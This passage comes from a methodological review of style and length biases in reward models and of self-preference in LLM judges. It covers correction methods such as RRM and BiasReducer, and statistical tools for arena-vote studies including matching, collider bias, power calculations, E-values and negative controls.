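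The reweighting narrowed the gap between the Easy and Hard scores without changing the overall average much. Hard is a favorable test for the method, though, because its weights are based on estimates of how each training pair affected performance on RM-Bench itself. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which was not used to set the weights.

Developers can also overcorrect through the training data. Fein and colleagues compared correct answers to school mathematics problems (171 words on average) with incorrect ones (184 words), then had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words. After the expansion, the oldest of their five reward models chose the correct answer more often, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, chose it less often.

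### Responses from other prompts

The corrections for length deal with one visible feature. In 2024, Tianqi Liu and colleagues proposed robust reward model training (RRM), which adds pairs containing responses to other prompts. The aim is to remove a preference for any feature unrelated to the prompt, without having to name the features in advance.

Take two prompts, one about how long savings take to double and one about repairing a washing machine. Each has a chosen response from a strong model and a rejected response from a weak one. RRM keeps the original pairs and adds new ones under the savings prompt:

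- Either savings answer beats either washing-machine answer, so the weak model's answer about savings beats the strong model's answer about washing machines.
- The two washing-machine answers tie with each other, because neither answers the question.

A reward model that always favours headings now gets some of these pairs wrong. If the strong model's repair instructions have headings and the weak model's don't, the reward model will score them differently when they should tie. The same applies to a reward model that favours an author's turns of phrase.

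This weakens author recognition but does not remove it. Suppose the strong model wins 80% of the original pairs, and the reward model simply adds a bonus $a$ to everything the strong model writes. On the original pairs alone, the best value is $a = \ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If the training data contain an equal number of ties, and each tie counts as half a win, the strong model's average share falls to 65%. The best value is then $\ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$, a little under half the original bonus. (This leaves out the pairs in which only one answer is on topic, where relevance should decide almost everything.)

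A more flexible reward model can keep the full bonus for the strong model's style by adding it only when a response answers the prompt. The two washing-machine answers then tie, any answer about savings beats both of them, and the strong model's response in the original pair still gets the full 1.39. The added pairs are consistent with this rule because they include no comparisons of relevant answers in which the weak model usually wins. RRM therefore discourages rewarding style in irrelevant answers, but in the comparisons that developers care about, which model wrote a response remains as good a predictor as before.

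In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared an RRM-based method with BiasReducer, which adjusts a reward model without retraining it. BiasReducer changes only the last step, in which the reward model turns its internal representation of a response, a list of numbers, into a score. For a named attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy, it finds the direction in which the representation changes as the attribute increases, and reduces the weight of that direction in the score. For a new set of responses, it selects the attributes that most affect the scores, which doesn't require data on which responses people preferred.

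Averaged over five reward models, the RRM-based method raised the RM-Bench Hard score from 52.5% to 56.7%, and the version of BiasReducer that combines several corrections raised it to 60.8%. The gap between the two methods was larger on a set of Arena votes chosen because style and preference conflict. One reward model was right on 20.3% of these votes before correction, 27.5% after the RRM-based training, and 56.1% after BiasReducer's edit. The comparison may understate RRM's benefit, because Liu and colleagues applied it as extra training to finished reward models.

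BiasReducer has an advantage on these tests because they cover the kinds of attribute it is told to look for. An author's style is harder to specify, since it includes phrasing, structure and the choice of what to mention, and some of those choices make answers better. Fein and colleagues class sensitivity to model style among the biases that are hard to remove with a simple linear correction, because the signal is entangled with the content.

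## Judges that favour their own responses

A language model used as an automated judge sometimes compares its own response with another model's. Strong models often pick their own, a tendency researchers call *self-preference*. Their responses may be better, or the judge may reward a style because it is familiar.

How often a judge picks its own responses doesn't by itself show whether it is biased towards them. Suppose a judge picks its own response in 70% of pairs. If independent graders prefer its responses in 65% of the same pairs, the judge picks them five percentage points too often. If the graders prefer them in 75%, it picks them five points too rarely.

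Even the five-point gap is a net figure. Out of 100 pairs, the judge's response is better in 65 and worse in 35. The judge might pick its own response in 56 of the 65 and in 14 of the 35. It would then have wrongly picked its own response 14 times and wrongly rejected it nine times, a difference of five.

An inaccurate judge can pick its own responses more or less often than graders do without favouring them. If a judge finds the better response 80% of the time, whoever wrote it, and graders prefer the judge's own responses in 65% of pairs, it will pick them in 59%, which is six points too few. If graders prefer its responses in only 10% of pairs, it will pick them in 26%, which is 16 points too many. Subtracting the graders' rate from the judge's can therefore make a weak model appear to favour itself when it is only bad at judging.

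### Recognition and preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This suggests that familiarity causes the preference.

Capability could also produce the correlation. A more capable model may be better at recognising its own summaries and also write better ones, so it would choose its own more often even if authorship made no difference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object to the early tests on similar grounds in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* If a model's responses are always better than a much weaker rival's, it is right to choose its own every time.

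### Questions with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where responses could be checked for correctness. Eleven judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters compared their own responses with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

The more accurate models chose their own responses more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. Most of these choices were justified. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own response in mathematics pairs with exactly one correct response, it was right 96.6% of the time.

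Yet in the mathematics pairs where Qwen2.5 72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own response 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because such pairs were rare. Suppose its response is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own response in all 96 and in 86% of the other four. It then picks its own response about 99.4 times, and about 96.5% of those choices are correct.

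Chen, Wei and colleagues call it "harmful" self-preference when a judge chooses its own wrong response, but the judge may be repeating the mistake it made when answering, rather than responding to authorship or style. For example, a model that wrongly uses simple interest will say that savings earning 5% a year double in 20 years. As a judge, it will probably prefer any response that says 20, whoever wrote it. Judges chose their own wrong responses less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict, which fits this explanation, since reasoning gives a judge a chance to find its mistake.

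### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's losing response with a losing response from another model. The judge compares each of them with the same better response. Its self-preference is the difference

$$P(\text{vote for own losing response}) - P(\text{vote for another model's losing response}).$$

If a judge supports its own wrong responses and another model's equally often, its authorship cannot explain its mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues used this comparison as a baseline in reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

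The results differ widely between judges. The table shows the average probability (%) that each judge gave to its own losing responses, and how much higher this was than the average it gave to other models' losing responses.

| Judge | Task | Own losing response | Excess over other models' | Losing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open-ended requests | 22.3 | 11.9 | 873 |
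| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

The smallest Qwen model chose more or less at random, whether the losing response was its own or another model's. Self-preference remained at about half of its original figure for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and at more than a third for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. But those last two seldom lose, so their estimates come from few questions.

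A judge might also support its own wrong answer more than another model's because it believes its own, for example if it thinks the answer is 20 years and the other model said 12. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so mistaken beliefs are unlikely to explain all of the remaining preference.

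The negative figure for GPT-4 is harder to interpret. News summaries can't be checked against a correct answer, so GPT-5 judged which ones had lost. If GPT-5's preferences are similar to GPT-4's, it would mark down a GPT-4 summary only for an obvious fault, which GPT-4 might also detect. Other models' summaries could lose for smaller faults. The comparison would then underestimate GPT-4's preference for its own writing.

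The baseline may also remove some of the effect of a familiar style. If the substitute comes from a smaller model in the judge's own family, its wording will be familiar too. The difference then measures only how much more the judge favours its own responses than a closely related model's.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

For open-ended requests, researchers need some other standard of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three models as "gold" judges: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their *DBG score* is the judge's win rate for its own responses minus the gold judges' win rate for the same responses. In theory, it equals

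$$E[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)],$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. The quality gap in favour of the judge's response is $\delta$, and $b$ is the judge's bias towards it. A judge that picks itself in 70% of pairs, when the gold figure is 65%, has a DBG score of five points.

The correction can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. In a comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3%, while the Llama model gave them 50.0%, which looks like self-preference by one model or the other. The gold judges gave the Qwen responses 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points, meaning that it rated its own responses lower than the gold judges did.

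The formula assumes that, apart from its bias, the judge assesses quality as accurately as the gold judges do, which isn't true of weak judges. Qwen2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, but a judge choosing at random would get the same score if the gold judges preferred Qwen's responses about 8% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues found that this model did choose at random. Qwen2.5 14B's much lower score of 2.1 points may therefore reflect better judging more than weaker self-preference.

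Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' responses in the same new style. They dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges for this test. These are the examples they give in the text, in percentage points.

| Judge | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
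| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

Between 39% and 70% of the score remained. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that content may too.

The drop could have another cause, because a rewriter can change quality along with style. A judge that guesses picks its own responses half the time, so if those responses win 31% of pairs by the gold standard, its DBG score is 19 points. If the rewriter improves them until they win 43%, the score falls to seven, although the judge is still guessing. As evidence that rewriting preserved the content, Chen, Wang and colleagues show that numerical representations of the texts' meaning overlapped before and after rewriting. However, correcting a figure or adding a caveat would hardly change such a representation.

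They also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations. The resulting assistants had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the assistants that Meta and Alibaba had tuned from the same base models. The shared training data probably made the two models' styles more alike, but it may also have brought their quality closer.

### When the gold judges share the bias

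A gold judge's bias carries over into the DBG score. Suppose people prefer the judge's responses in 60% of pairs, the gold judges in 65% and the judge itself in 70%. The judge's true excess over people is ten points, but the DBG score is five because it compares the judge with the gold judges. If the gold judges had the same preferences as the judge, the score would be zero.

Chen, Wang and colleagues chose gold judges from other model families, which prevents the judges from grading their own writing. This does not remove biases that automated judges share, such as the preference for sycophantic answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in automated judges but not in people.

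Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their gold judges against people on 100 pairs of responses. People preferred Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.1 8B in 63% of pairs and the gold judges did in 66%, and the people and judges agreed on 74 pairs. The margin of error on the three-point difference is about ten points, larger than most of the DBG scores for large models. Because both responses in each pair came from Llama models, the check provides little evidence about whether the gold judges prefer one company's style to another's.

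*Play Favorites* (2025) also relies on an independent judge, but uses a regression that allows some judges to be stricter than others. It still finds that models favour themselves and their own families. This result also depends on how good the independent judge is.

### Different judges, the same responses

Researchers don't need to measure quality if several judges assess the same responses. If a Qwen judge ranks a response third and other judges rank it fifth, the response's quality cannot explain the difference, because they all ranked the same response.

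Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour responses from that model or its family. They collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and compared the scores given by reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers converted the scores for each prompt into ranks. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model, or that model's family, slightly higher than the other groups did.

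Training data also mattered, as reward models trained on preference data that included Tulu's responses favoured Tulu more than those trained on the Skywork data did. But when Malik and colleagues compared reward models with the same training data, the lean towards the base model remained. A reward model's preference for an author can thus come from both its base model and which authors won in its training pairs.

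Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. Judges from four model families compared responses from every pair of families to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own responses, so the study measures preference for a family. Write the share of wins that judge family $j$ gives to response family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

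where $b_c$ is the general strength of family $c$ and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support it gets from judge $j$. A natural measure of bias compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the other three. That equals $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, so it mixes bias with strength. Comparing the support that family $f$ gets from its own judge with what it gets from the other judges leaves $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

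| Family | Wins from its own judge | Wins from other judges | Natural measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The natural measure of judges' bias towards their own responses had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of their model families. It made Qwen, the strongest family, look very biased and Yi, the weakest, look impartial, although their corrected figures are the same.

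Guessing could explain why Yi's judge scored Yi higher than the other judges did. Across the panel, judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the responses was reversed, and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties. An unreliable judge therefore gives every family close to 50%, which is more than a weak family would get from a reliable judge. Yi's judge gave Yi 49.7%. Guessing can't fully explain the effect in the other three families, because their own judges scored them above 50% as well as higher than the other judges did.

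Human labels give some further evidence that response quality doesn't explain the same-family preference. On 248 pairs where two researchers had agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to a regression raised the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. But the researchers often disagreed on other pairs, so their verdicts are a noisy measure of quality.

### Current models

The models in these studies are mostly from 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions from American physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven.

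Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. In a ranking of eight, moving up one place means one more win out of seven, so this is equivalent to about 17 percentage points of win rate. In simulated conversations with patients, the effect was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, or roughly eight to nine points. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect on the physicians' questions, by 0.094 places, so it doesn't depend on being told which model wrote the answer.

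Guessing could raise the figure for models with weak answers, such as Yi, but not for models with strong answers. All eight figures were positive.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a different result when models scored selections made by themselves and by others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave others', but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. After the analysis adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad ones, no positive self-preference remained.

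These studies measure different things, so no single percentage describes how much self-preference remains after controlling for quality. In the reproductions by Roytburg and colleagues, about a tenth of the support judges gave to their own losing responses remained. Awuni and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues report differences between judges over all responses, good and bad.

### Familiar wording or shared opinions

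Judges can also disagree about a response for reasons other than style. A model that rates one drug as the best treatment will recommend it and give high rankings to other answers that do the same. Comparing judges on the same answer does not remove this effect, because the judges disagree about whether the answer is good.

The best evidence for familiarity comes from measuring how predictable a text is to a judge. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every response. Tokens in responses from the judge's own family were about twice as probable, on average, as those in other responses. When they added this measure to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

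Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes 61% of the preference. A text can be predictable because of its phrasing or its content. If a model's answer is that the savings double in 20 years, it will assign "20" a higher probability than "14.2" in any style. To separate the two, researchers could give a judge pairs of responses that make the same claims, one in the judge's usual wording and the other in another model's.

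## Choosing controls and checking what they miss

A researcher at an arena wants to test the claim that users prefer answers with bold headings. A bold heading adds both a label for part of the answer and heavy type that makes the label stand out. Deleting the heading removes both, while keeping its words in ordinary type removes only the bold. She decides that the claim is about the bold type, so she wants to measure the difference in votes between two answers with the same words, one with its headings in bold and one without.

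She also needs a rule for recognising bold headings. Zilinskas and colleagues count a line that starts with hash signs as a header and any phrase between double asterisks as bold text, so they count a heading made by bolding a whole line as bold text. She counts any short line that stands alone and appears in bold on the voter's screen as a bold heading. She writes down this rule and the kinds of prompt she will include before looking at the votes.

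### What each control holds fixed

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model terms | Each model's average strength | Differences in quality between one model's answers, and its strengths in particular subjects | Many votes, and models that use headings only some of the time |
| Same-model pairs | The model's capability on each prompt | The quality of the two responses | Few pairs have headings in only one response |
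| Matching on measured correctness | Whether the final answer is right | Explanation, depth and relevance | Only prompts with checkable answers qualify |
| Blinded quality ratings | Quality, as far as raters can judge it | Anything the raters miss | Expert time |
| Content-preserving rewrites | Claims, reasoning and errors | Accidental changes by the rewriter | New votes, and someone to check the rewrites |

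A rewrite is the best control for this claim, because a short program can remove the bold type without changing any words. But the rewritten responses need new votes, and arenas already have hundreds of thousands of old ones. The researcher can start with the old votes, using model terms and a measure of quality as controls, and run the rewrite experiment if the result looks promising.

Blinded ratings are one such measure. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), evaluators compared answers from four AI systems on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, using a five-point scale for each. The software displayed both answers identically, so evaluators could not recognise a system by its visual style. Citations were harder to blind, because the choice of sources could reveal which system had written the answer.

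Identical display is especially important in a study of headings. If raters see only plain text, the headings can't influence their ratings, so adjusting for those ratings doesn't remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Rating different aspects of quality on separate scales also helps. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors and inconsistencies had relatively little weight in predicting their raters' overall scores, so an analyst who adjusted only for an overall score could leave much of the difference in accuracy uncontrolled. Random error in the ratings also leaves some of the difference in quality uncontrolled. In a linear regression where headings and quality are only weakly correlated, adjusting for the ratings removes only about half of the bias from quality if half of their variance is noise.

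### Matching on correctness

For prompts with checkable answers, the researcher can mark each response right or wrong instead of relying on raters' impressions, then keep only the pairs in which both responses are right or both are wrong. If responses with bold headings still win more than half of these pairs, the reason can't be that they are more often correct.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, did much of this with 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. They started with 8,035 mathematics prompts and used GPT-5.2 to find the 2,773 that had a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked the responses, and Jung and colleagues kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models agreed.

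Both responses were right in 67% of these pairs and only one was right in 23%, which leaves about 10% with two wrong answers. When only one was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. Some of their mistakes were on problems with discount rates, taxes and square roots, where a wrong figure is easy to miss. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

Something other than the final answer must have decided those votes, and Jung and colleagues suggest it was the style of explanation. They had GPT-5.2 label the responses for six traits. Of the winning responses, 50% were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had a rich structure. Without the same figures for the losing responses, these percentages don't show which traits helped. Conciseness and elaboration, which are near opposites, were also about equally common among the winners.

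Jung and colleagues also measured how many traits the two responses in a pair shared. The overlap was 0.3 in pairs where both responses were right and voters picked a winner, compared with 0.5 for responses paired at random. They take this as a sign that winners stood out in style. But GPT-5.2 labelled each pair by comparing its two responses, which may have exaggerated the contrast. A better comparison would be with pairs where both responses were right but voters declared a tie.

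The study therefore shows that people have preferences between correct answers, but it doesn't estimate the effect of any style. To estimate the effect of bold headings, for example, the researcher would take the same pairs, select those in which only one response has bold headings, and add model terms.

An earlier study, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), applied the same idea to automated judges. It kept only passages with true answers and tested whether two judges preferred versions longer than 300 words. They chose the long passage 40% to 55.5% of the time, depending on the judge and dataset, and the paper found no significant preference for length.

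### What correct answers can still differ in

Two correct answers to the savings question can both end with 14.2 years, although one derives the formula and the other only states the result. If the answer with the derivation also has headings, matching on correctness will attribute to the headings votes that raters cast because of the derivation.

Experts make such distinctions too. The annotator instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describe an elegant proof as one that uses a clever trick, a symmetry or a principled shortcut, and an inelegant one as pages of algebra or casework, though both can be correct. Working programs can differ in quality too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from BigCodeArena, a site where people can run the code before choosing. Running a program shows whether it works, but people also care about its efficiency, its interface,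 and how easy it is to read and maintain.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) paired correct answers that went straight to the solution with correct answers that abandoned one approach and tried another. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the judge, strongly preferred the direct answers, which were also shorter. The preference may reflect style (brevity) or content (cleaner reasoning), and matching the answers on correctness can't separate the two.

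### How matching can create a bias

Correctness is a result of capability, and selecting responses by a result can create a new correlation. Suppose that half of an arena's answers come from a strong model and half from a weak one, and that both use headings equally often. The strong model is right 90% of the time, with or without headings. The weak model is right in 60% of its answers with headings and 30% of those without, because it uses headings when it works through a problem in steps.

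Suppose a site pairs answers at random, and a researcher looks at the pairs in which only one answer has headings. Voters ignore the headings. When both answers are right or both are wrong, voters prefer the stronger model's answer, which is better explained, and they choose at random if the same model wrote both.

| Pairs kept | Plain answers by the strong model | Answers with headings by the strong model | How often headings win |
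|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Both wrong | 12.5% | 20% | 53.8% |
| Both groups together | – | – | 44.5% |

The researcher would conclude that users dislike headings, although the users in the example ignore them. A weak model seldom gets a plain answer right, so most of the plain answers left after the selection come from the strong model. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. Keeping the pairs with two wrong answers offsets the bias a little, but there are too few such pairs to cancel it.

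Model terms would solve the problem here, because the site records which model wrote each answer. They would not help if a single model were better at some questions than others and the same selection occurred among its own answers. A large difference between the results for pairs with two right answers and pairs with two wrong ones is a warning sign, but it can also be real, since voters may rely more on layout when both answers are bad.

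Other matching steps also affect which pairs remain. Jung and colleagues dropped 630 pairs because their two automated graders disagreed, and these were probably the pairs hardest to judge for correctness. A result from the remaining pairs applies to mathematics questions with clear answers, but may not apply to requests for recipes or advice.

### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment avoids these problems by giving every answer both layouts. For each prompt, the researcher prepares four versions.

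| | Plain headings | Bold headings |
|---|---|---|
| Strong content | 14.2 years, correctly derived | The same words, with the headings in bold |
| Weak content | 20 years, from simple interest | The same words, with the headings in bold |

The researcher first writes the headings into both the stronger model's text and the weaker model's text, then has a program remove the bold type from one copy of each. This avoids the changes in content that a rewriter can introduce. The two texts should have the same number of headings and be about equally long.

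Each voter sees one pair per prompt. The researcher assigns the pairs and their left and right positions at random. She doesn't tell voters what the study is about. She also doesn't show anyone the same text in both plain and bold versions, since that would reveal the purpose.

The style effect comes from pairs in which a text with bold headings is compared with a plain copy of the same content. If the bold version wins 54% of the votes when the content is strong and 60% when it is weak, its average win rate of 57% measures the overall effect of bold headings. The six-point difference shows that bold headings help weak answers more than strong ones.

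A third comparison, between the plain strong text and the bold weak one, shows whether layout can make people choose the worse answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4, acting as the judge, reversed its choice after bold text was added to the losing response. In one case, both responses solved a mathematics problem correctly, but the original winner was slightly more rigorous. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such reversals happen. The share of votes for the bold weak text would measure that.

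The experiment measures the effect of bold type on headings that are already there, so it can't show whether adding headings to an answer without any would help. To test that too, she could add a third version with the heading lines deleted. A change in votes would then also reflect the value of the labels themselves, which help readers find what they need.

### How many votes the study needs

In the French votes, responses with one standard deviation more bold text had an estimated 11% higher odds of winning, which is a reasonable effect size to plan for. At an odds ratio of 1.11, bold headings win about 52.6% of decisive votes, and the study has to distinguish that from 50%.

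For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the approximate number of votes is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(0.526 - 0.5)^2} \approx 2{,}900.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two sides are nearly even. The result uses the unrounded win rate. Because the margin is squared, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many votes.

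The 2,900 votes must each pick a winner between two answers, exactly one of which has bold headings. In Jung and colleagues' data, voters picked a winner between correct answers only 56% of the time. At that rate, the study would need about 5,200 comparisons. Voters may declare even more ties between two copies of the same text.

Matching on correctness alone would leave too few votes. In Jung and colleagues' data, it leaves about 800 decisive votes between two correct answers, out of more than 135,000 total votes. Even if exactly one answer in each of those pairs had bold headings, the sample could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 1.22 or more.

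To test whether the effect depends on content quality, the researcher has to compare two estimates, each with its own error. If one odds ratio is 1.11 times the other, detecting the difference takes about 11,500 votes, half on strong content and half on weak.

Careless voting further increases the number of votes needed. Arena users picked a winner 79% of the time when the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there", although the two replies often hardly differed. If a fifth of the voters in the experiment chose at random, a 2.6-point lead among the others would shrink to 2.1 points overall, and the study would need about 4,500 votes instead of 2,900.

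All these figures assume that the votes are independent. But people have lasting tastes, as the Community Alignment data showed, so ten votes from one person are less informative than one vote from each of ten people. If each person casts $m$ votes and two votes by the same person have correlation $\rho$, the required number is multiplied by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and 2,900 votes become about 4,200.

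Prompts have the same effect, because bold headings may suit a repair guide better than a poem. If votes on the same prompt also have a correlation of 0.05, 100 prompts will always provide less information than 2,000 independent votes on different prompts (100/0.05), however many people vote. To match 2,900 independent votes, the researcher would need more than 145 prompts, and preferably several hundred.

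Correcting old votes in this way requires user identifiers, which the French data lack. Zilinskas and colleagues instead resampled their votes by calendar week, and the interval for bold text hardly changed, from 8.8–13.6% to 8.7–13.3%. Resampling by week allows for changes in the site's users and models over time, but it can't show how many of the votes came from the same people.

### How much hidden quality would explain the result

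A researcher with only old votes can ask how large an unmeasured difference in quality would have to be to produce the result if headings had no effect. Epidemiologists use this kind of *sensitivity analysis* when they can't run a trial. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed a simple version, called the *E-value*, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*.

It uses risk ratios, which compare probabilities instead of odds. Let $a$ be the ratio by which the hidden factor is more common where the feature is present, and $b$ the ratio by which it raises the chance of the outcome. The largest risk ratio that the hidden factor could create on its own is

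$$\frac{ab}{a + b - 1}.$$

The E-value is the value that $a$ and $b$ must both reach for this to equal the observed risk ratio, $RR$. Setting them equal and solving gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

An odds ratio overstates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, as winning a vote is. VanderWeele and Ding recommend using the square root of the odds ratio instead. For an odds ratio of 1.11, the square root is about 1.05, which matches the rise from a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. The E-value is then 1.05 + √(1.05 × 0.05), or about 1.29 when calculated with the unrounded square root.

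In this study, the hidden factor might be that one answer explains things better than its rival. To account for the whole result, better explanations would have to be 1.29 times as common among answers with bold headings whose rival has none as among all other answers. A better explanation would also have to make an answer 1.29 times as likely to win, beyond the effects of everything the regression already adjusts for. A difference of that size seems quite possible.

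The E-value describes the worst case, so a factor with both ratios at 1.29 doesn't always explain the whole difference in win rate. Suppose 58% of the answers with bold headings and 45% of the others contain a better explanation, which raises the chance of winning from 44.2% to 57.1%. Both ratios are about 1.29. The answers with bold headings would then win 51.7% of the time even if headings had no effect, which is about two thirds of the way from 50% to 52.6%.

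The two ratios don't have to be equal either. If a factor strongly affects votes, it can be split more evenly between the two sides and still explain the result. In Jung and colleagues' data, when only one answer in a pair was correct, it won 74% of the time, so the wrong one won at most 26%. With an effect that strong, correctness could explain the result even if it were less than 10% more common on the side with bold headings.

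*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming likely confounders, as above, and comparing the E-value with the influence of measured factors. In the French data, for example, adding model terms lowered the odds ratio for bold text from 1.29 to 1.11. Differences between models therefore accounted for more than half of the association, and another confounder of similar strength would remove the rest.

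The guidelines also call for an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For the French estimate, that end is 8.8% higher odds, which gives an E-value of about 1.26. This is only slightly lower than the 1.29 for the estimate itself, because the large sample makes the interval narrow. More votes could not raise it above 1.29, since the size of the association sets that limit. By comparison, VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study with an E-value of 7.2, in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those who were exclusively breastfed.

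A low E-value is not evidence that headings have no effect, and VanderWeele and Ding set no threshold for an acceptable one. They suggest that expecting a low value before a study can be a reason to wait for a randomised trial, and a site can run one on headings fairly cheaply. The E-value also doesn't account for selection bias, so it wouldn't reveal a problem created by matching on correctness.

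### A feature that voters cannot see

The researcher can test her analysis of old votes by repeating it with a feature that can't affect anyone's choice. Most chatbots write in Markdown, which the site converts into formatted text. A model can start a list item with a hyphen or an asterisk, and the reader sees the same bullet point either way. If answers with hyphens seem to win more votes than answers with asterisks, something other than the hyphens must be responsible.

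Epidemiologists call such a feature a *negative control*. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), it must not affect the outcome, and it must have the same sources of bias as the feature under study. Having an odd number of words meets only the first condition. It would show no effect however badly confounded the study was, because strong models are no more likely than weak ones to write answers with an odd number of words.

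Hyphens meet the second condition if strong models use them more often than weak ones. A regression without model terms would then make hyphens appear to win votes, just as bold text did in the earlier example of a strong and a weak model. Adding model terms should make this apparent effect disappear. If it doesn't, the regression has not removed the differences between models.

The check is less informative about differences between answers from the same model. A model may write headings when it works carefully but choose between hyphens and asterisks arbitrarily. Hyphens would then show no effect even though correctness still inflated the coefficient for headings. The researcher should therefore look for an invisible feature that, within each model's answers, is related to correctness or to the blinded ratings about as strongly as headings are.

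Bots and colleagues advise researchers to define a null result in advance. Here, the check might pass only if the 95% interval for the invisible feature's odds ratio lies entirely between 0.90 and 1.11, which are equal effects in opposite directions. With 2,900 independent votes, an estimate of exactly 1 would have an interval from about 0.93 to 1.08 and would pass. With 500 votes, the same estimate would have an interval from about 0.84 to 1.19, which is too wide to pass.

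*Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, warns that two opposite biases can cancel and produce a null result, and that an apparent effect can come from collider bias, measurement error or missing data instead of an unmeasured confounder. If hyphens win only after the researcher matches on correctness, the matching probably caused the result, and she should rerun the analysis without it.

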